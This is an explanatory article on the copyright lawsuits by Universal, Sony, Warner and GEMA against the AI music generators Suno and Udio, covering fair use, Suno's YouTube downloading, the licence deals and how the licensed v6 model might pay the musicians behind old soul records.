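A month before the leak, The Atlantic had published a search tool for more than 21 million tracks in datasets used to train AI. The singer SZA found 238 of her songs there and thought some were unreleased. Paste Magazine's *SZA, Kenny Beats speak out against their catalogs being used* (2026) quotes her complaining that she had not yet heard "a white AI song" and asking, "why so disproportionate?" The producer Kenny Beats accused Suno's staff of "stealing from countless struggling musicians".

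A match in the tool doesn't prove that Suno in particular trained on a song, and the tool can't confirm SZA's impression that AI companies draw disproportionately on Black musicians. But her objection is especially strong for generated samples, because the soul and funk that producers want to imitate came mainly from Black American musicians, many of whom earned little from the original recordings.

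SZA also wrote that nothing anyone could say would make the training acceptable to her. Universal and Sony, by contrast, say in their lawsuit that AI companies can build such products if they buy licences.

### The fair use argument

Suno concedes that it copied recordings and argues that this was fair use. US judges consider four factors: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work copied, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

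Suno's lawyers describe the training as a "back-end technological process, invisible to the public", which leads to a new product that doesn't infringe. They call this "quintessential fair use", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* (2026). On this view, the system uses the training copies only to learn how music works, and nobody listens to them for pleasure. When the record companies first sued, Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, said the technology was designed to make "completely new outputs" (SiliconANGLE, 2024). The Munich court's later finding that Suno had memorised some songs makes it harder to maintain that every output is completely new.

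Universal and Sony reply that Suno copied creative works in full, for profit, to make more music for the same listeners. Suno can hardly deny that songs are creative or that it copied whole recordings, so the dispute is mostly about the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market.

One kind of market harm is losing fees for training. Universal and Sony can point to the licences AI companies have since bought, which show that a market exists. They also quote Antonio Rodriguez, an early investor, who said he probably would not have invested in Suno if it had started with record company deals. Suno can object that the argument is circular, because anyone accused of copying could have paid for permission instead.

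The companies also argue that a flood of AI music will dilute the market. In their second lawsuit, they cite Deezer's finding that AI tracks made up more than half of its daily uploads in July 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). Upload counts overstate the competition, because AI songs get a far smaller share of Deezer's streams.

Replacing sample licences would be a more direct harm. Universal and Sony write that people who might have licensed a recording could "generate an AI-soundalike at virtually no cost". Young Guru describes much the same thing in hip-hop. A producer can use a loop from Suno in place of one cleared from an old record, so a judge could find substitution without accepting that a flood of AI music harms every musician.

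Guru's estimate would be weak evidence of that substitution, since it doesn't show how many producers would otherwise have paid for clearance. The fourth factor also concerns the market for the works that Suno copied. A producer who generates a soul ballad may have deprived a rights holder of a licence fee, but it is hard to say which of thousands of old singles the producer would have sampled. A fall in Universal's and Sony's total sample income would be better evidence, especially if it followed the release of better music generators and had no other obvious cause.

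A producer can lawfully hire a band to imitate the sound of an old record, and the record's owner loses the same fee. Suno can also argue that if copyright law allows that loss, it shouldn't count against a music generator. Universal and Sony respond that replacing a licence is "especially aberrant" when the AI company infringed the recording it replaced. The outcome may depend on whether the judge compares only the finished loop with a band's imitation, or also considers that the band did not have to copy the whole record to learn its style.

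Hypebeast's *Bad Bunny, Taylor Swift Among 21 Million Artists* argues that The Atlantic's datasets weaken the fair use defence by identifying the music that AI companies needed. The datasets help to prove copying, but Suno has already admitted to copying, and fair use is a defence for people who copied.

How Suno obtained the recordings could matter more. According to Complete Music Update (2026), rulings in other American AI cases suggest that training on pirated material is not fair use, and that market dilution can defeat a fair use defence. Universal and Sony accuse Suno of "stream ripping", or making permanent copies of music offered only for streaming. YouTube encrypts the address of each media file with a regularly changing code called a rolling cipher. Suno admits that it downloaded YouTube audio with a program called YT-DLP, but denies that this was unlawful.

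Universal and Sony also bring a claim under section 1201 of US copyright law, which bans bypassing technology that controls access to a protected work. They say fair use is no defence to that claim. Suno calls it "a gambit" to get around fair use and argues that section 1201 covers controls on access, not copying. Since anyone can play a song on YouTube, the dispute is partly about whether YouTube's rolling cipher controls access or copying.

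### The state of the lawsuits

The three big record companies sued Suno and Udio. Universal and Warner have settled with Udio, Warner has also settled with Suno, and Sony has settled with neither.

| Case | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Universal against Udio | Settled in October 2025, with a licence |
| Warner against Udio | Settled in November 2025, with a licence |
| Sony against Udio | Open, with a second suit filed in July 2026 over 30,117 recordings |
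| Warner against Suno | Settled in November 2025, with a licence |
| Universal and Sony against Suno, first suit | Open, over 560 recordings |
| Universal and Sony against Suno, second suit | Open, over 60,202 recordings |
| GEMA against Suno, Munich | GEMA won on 31 July 2026, but the judgment is not final |

Sony sued Udio again because a judge would not let it add the recordings to its original case, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again*. In the Suno case, Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV likewise refused on 18 August 2026 to let Universal and Sony add 61,026 recordings. He suggested a separate case, which they filed a month later.

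The record companies seek up to $150,000 from Suno for each recording, which comes to $84 million for the first suit and about $9 billion for the second. Suno argues that any infringement was innocent and that the court could therefore award as little as $200 a recording, or $112,000 for the first suit and about $12 million for the second. The record companies also want up to $2,500 for each time Suno bypassed YouTube's protection.

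These claims can cover old soul records because of a 2018 change in the law, which came too late for Syl Johnson's case against Cypress Hill. Universal and Sony plead a separate infringement claim for recordings made before 15 February 1972.

In its answer to the second suit on 20 October, Suno accused the record companies of trying to extend a monopoly over music, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). Ten days later, Suno asked Saylor to pause that suit until he rules on fair use in the first one. The same day, he postponed the deadline from January to 22 June 2027 for motions that could decide the first suit without a trial, as PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports. A fair use decision is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027, and the losing side could appeal.

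GEMA collects royalties for songwriters and publishers in Germany, so its victory over Suno concerns compositions, not recordings. The victory is narrower than the headline *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) suggests. It concerns songs that Suno had memorised, and a generated soul loop with a new melody would be a different case.

Settling with the large record companies would not end all of Suno's legal disputes. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026) lists lawsuits by the Danish and Canadian songwriters' societies and by the publisher Round Hill Music, which says its damages could reach $1 billion. Jason Isbell and three other artists accuse Suno of exploiting their names and likenesses. Jamendo has sued over about 55,600 tracks that it says were available only for non-commercial academic research.

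### What the licences allow

Universal's agreement with Udio covers recordings and compositions and includes a "compensatory legal settlement" of undisclosed size, according to UNB. Udio has since signed deals with Warner, the independent labels' agency Merlin and the publisher Kobalt. Because Udio no longer allows downloads, these licences do not help producers who want samples.

Suno still allows downloads, which makes Warner's licence more relevant to hip-hop. When Warner Music Group announced the agreement in November 2025, it said that artists and songwriters could opt in to the use of their "name, image, likeness, voice and compositions in new AI songs".

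A singer might be able to refuse an official imitation of her voice but have had no say in whether Suno trained on her records. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said Warner had decided which music to provide. *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) reports that neither company disclosed how many songs this involved or whether artists could opt out.

Independent artists with Believe or its distributor TuneCore may have more control. Only "participating" artists and labels are included in the new models, and those who consent will receive payment, according to Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models*. In April 2026 Believe blocked distribution of songs made with Suno's earlier models, but it now accepts songs its artists make with the new ones.

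### The licensed model

Suno released the new models, called v6, on 9 September 2026 and said it would retire the old ones that day. Brody said the company had trained v6 "from scratch" using licensed music from Suno's partners and data about users, without recordings from Universal or Sony. Suno gives each user two versions of a song and records which one they prefer. It says its user data consists of these preferences, not the audio that people upload.

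Universal and Sony argue that Suno indirectly trained v6 on unlicensed music too, according to Campbell (2026), in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*. The older models could still have some influence on v6 even if Suno used none of their audio. For example, any preferences Suno collected before September came from people comparing songs made by models trained on unlicensed records.

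Guru made his estimate six months before v6 came out, so any Suno loops he had in mind came from models that Suno had trained without these licences. Rappers can still release music that contains those loops.

If Brody's account is right, v6 wasn't trained directly on Universal's James Brown or B.B. King recordings. It could still have been trained on Warner's soul records. Warner owns Atlantic, which released many of Aretha Franklin's best-known songs, but Warner hasn't said whether it supplied them. Suno also blocks prompts that name a known artist or song, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), but that does little to hinder a producer who only wants a 1972 soul ballad.

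Since 3 September Suno has limited downloads to 20 a month for Pro subscribers and 60 for Premier subscribers. Free users get seven in total. At $8 and $24 a month, both paid plans work out at 40 cents a download, against 10 to 13 cents for a sample from Splice. But each Suno download can be a whole song with several usable passages, and a producer can still listen to hundreds of songs before choosing which to download. The cap is more likely to restrict people who upload AI songs in bulk than producers who need a few good loops.

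Suno now also prohibits users from getting songs out by "recording or stream ripping". Universal and Sony accuse Suno of stream ripping from YouTube.

### Would a 1970s musician be paid?

A producer with a Pro subscription might ask v6 for "1972 soul ballad, electric piano, pleading falsetto" and build a rap song on the result. Suno shares an undisclosed part of its revenue with its partners, who Brody said "are responsible for figuring out how to distribute that capital". The arrangements he described don't link payments to the records that influenced a particular loop.

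Artists who opt in are supposed to be paid when users make music with products built around those artists. When v6 launched, Shulman said these products were still in development. They also wouldn't apply to the producer's prompt, because it names no artist. A singer whose style resembles the result would depend on a share of the general revenue.

That share could be very small. If Warner received $20 million a year from Suno for a million recordings and divided it equally, each recording would earn $20 a year, and a singer entitled to half would get $10. In the earlier example, a single cleared sample brought the singer $2,500. These figures are invented, and Warner might instead favour popular recordings. That would help Aretha Franklin's estate but leave even less for the singer of a forgotten single.

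The singer gets nothing if the owner of the master has no agreement with Suno or didn't supply the record. If the owner has an agreement and supplied the record, her share still depends on her contract and any unrecovered advances, as it does with an ordinary sample. After Universal settled with Udio, Irving Azoff, who founded the Music Artists Coalition, said of AI deals in general that "artists end up on the sidelines with scraps," Rolling Stone India reported.

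Whether a songwriter is paid depends on the publisher instead. BMG's agreement with Suno covers compositions as well as recordings and settles Suno's past use of BMG's works, so a writer published by BMG might be paid. But if a song has several publishers, a writer whose publisher has licensed its works could be paid while a co-writer whose publisher hasn't gets nothing.

The American Federation of Musicians, the main union for US instrumentalists, sued Universal and Warner in June 2026 over their deals with Udio and Warner's deal with Suno. The suit relies on a "new use" clause in the union's agreement with record companies. The union says the companies failed to declare which recordings they had licensed or to ensure that members who played on them were paid, according to Complete Music Update's *US musicians' union sues Universal and Warner over AI deals* (2026). In July the union filed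 an amended complaint that also named Warner Records and Atlantic, as Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner* reports.

Universal told PYMNTS that its licences ensure compensation for "artists and songwriters", a phrase that leaves out session players. It also said the union had sued during contract negotiations, where the two sides could resolve the issue.

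| Person on a 1970s soul record | When a producer clears a sample | When a producer generates one with v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | Often paid, through the owner of the master | Perhaps a small share, if the owner supplied the record to Suno |
| Songwriter | Usually paid, through the publisher | Perhaps a small share, if the publisher has a deal |
| Session player | Usually unpaid | Depends on the union's lawsuit and the terms of the original session |

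If the union wins, some session players who get nothing from ordinary samples could earn money from AI licences. A drummer would still need to prove that he played on a licensed recording and that the union agreement covered the session. If Suno left out Universal's recordings, James Brown's drummers would have no claim on v6's revenue, even if a producer used v6 to generate something very close to their style.

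Producers may eventually have to pay more than the subscription fee. Under Suno's terms, rights holders "may also have the right to collect revenue" when someone distributes its output on other platforms. If record companies used that provision to claim part of a rap song's income, a generated loop would carry a royalty, as a sample can. The money would go to Suno's partners, who would not necessarily own the old records that the loop most resembled.
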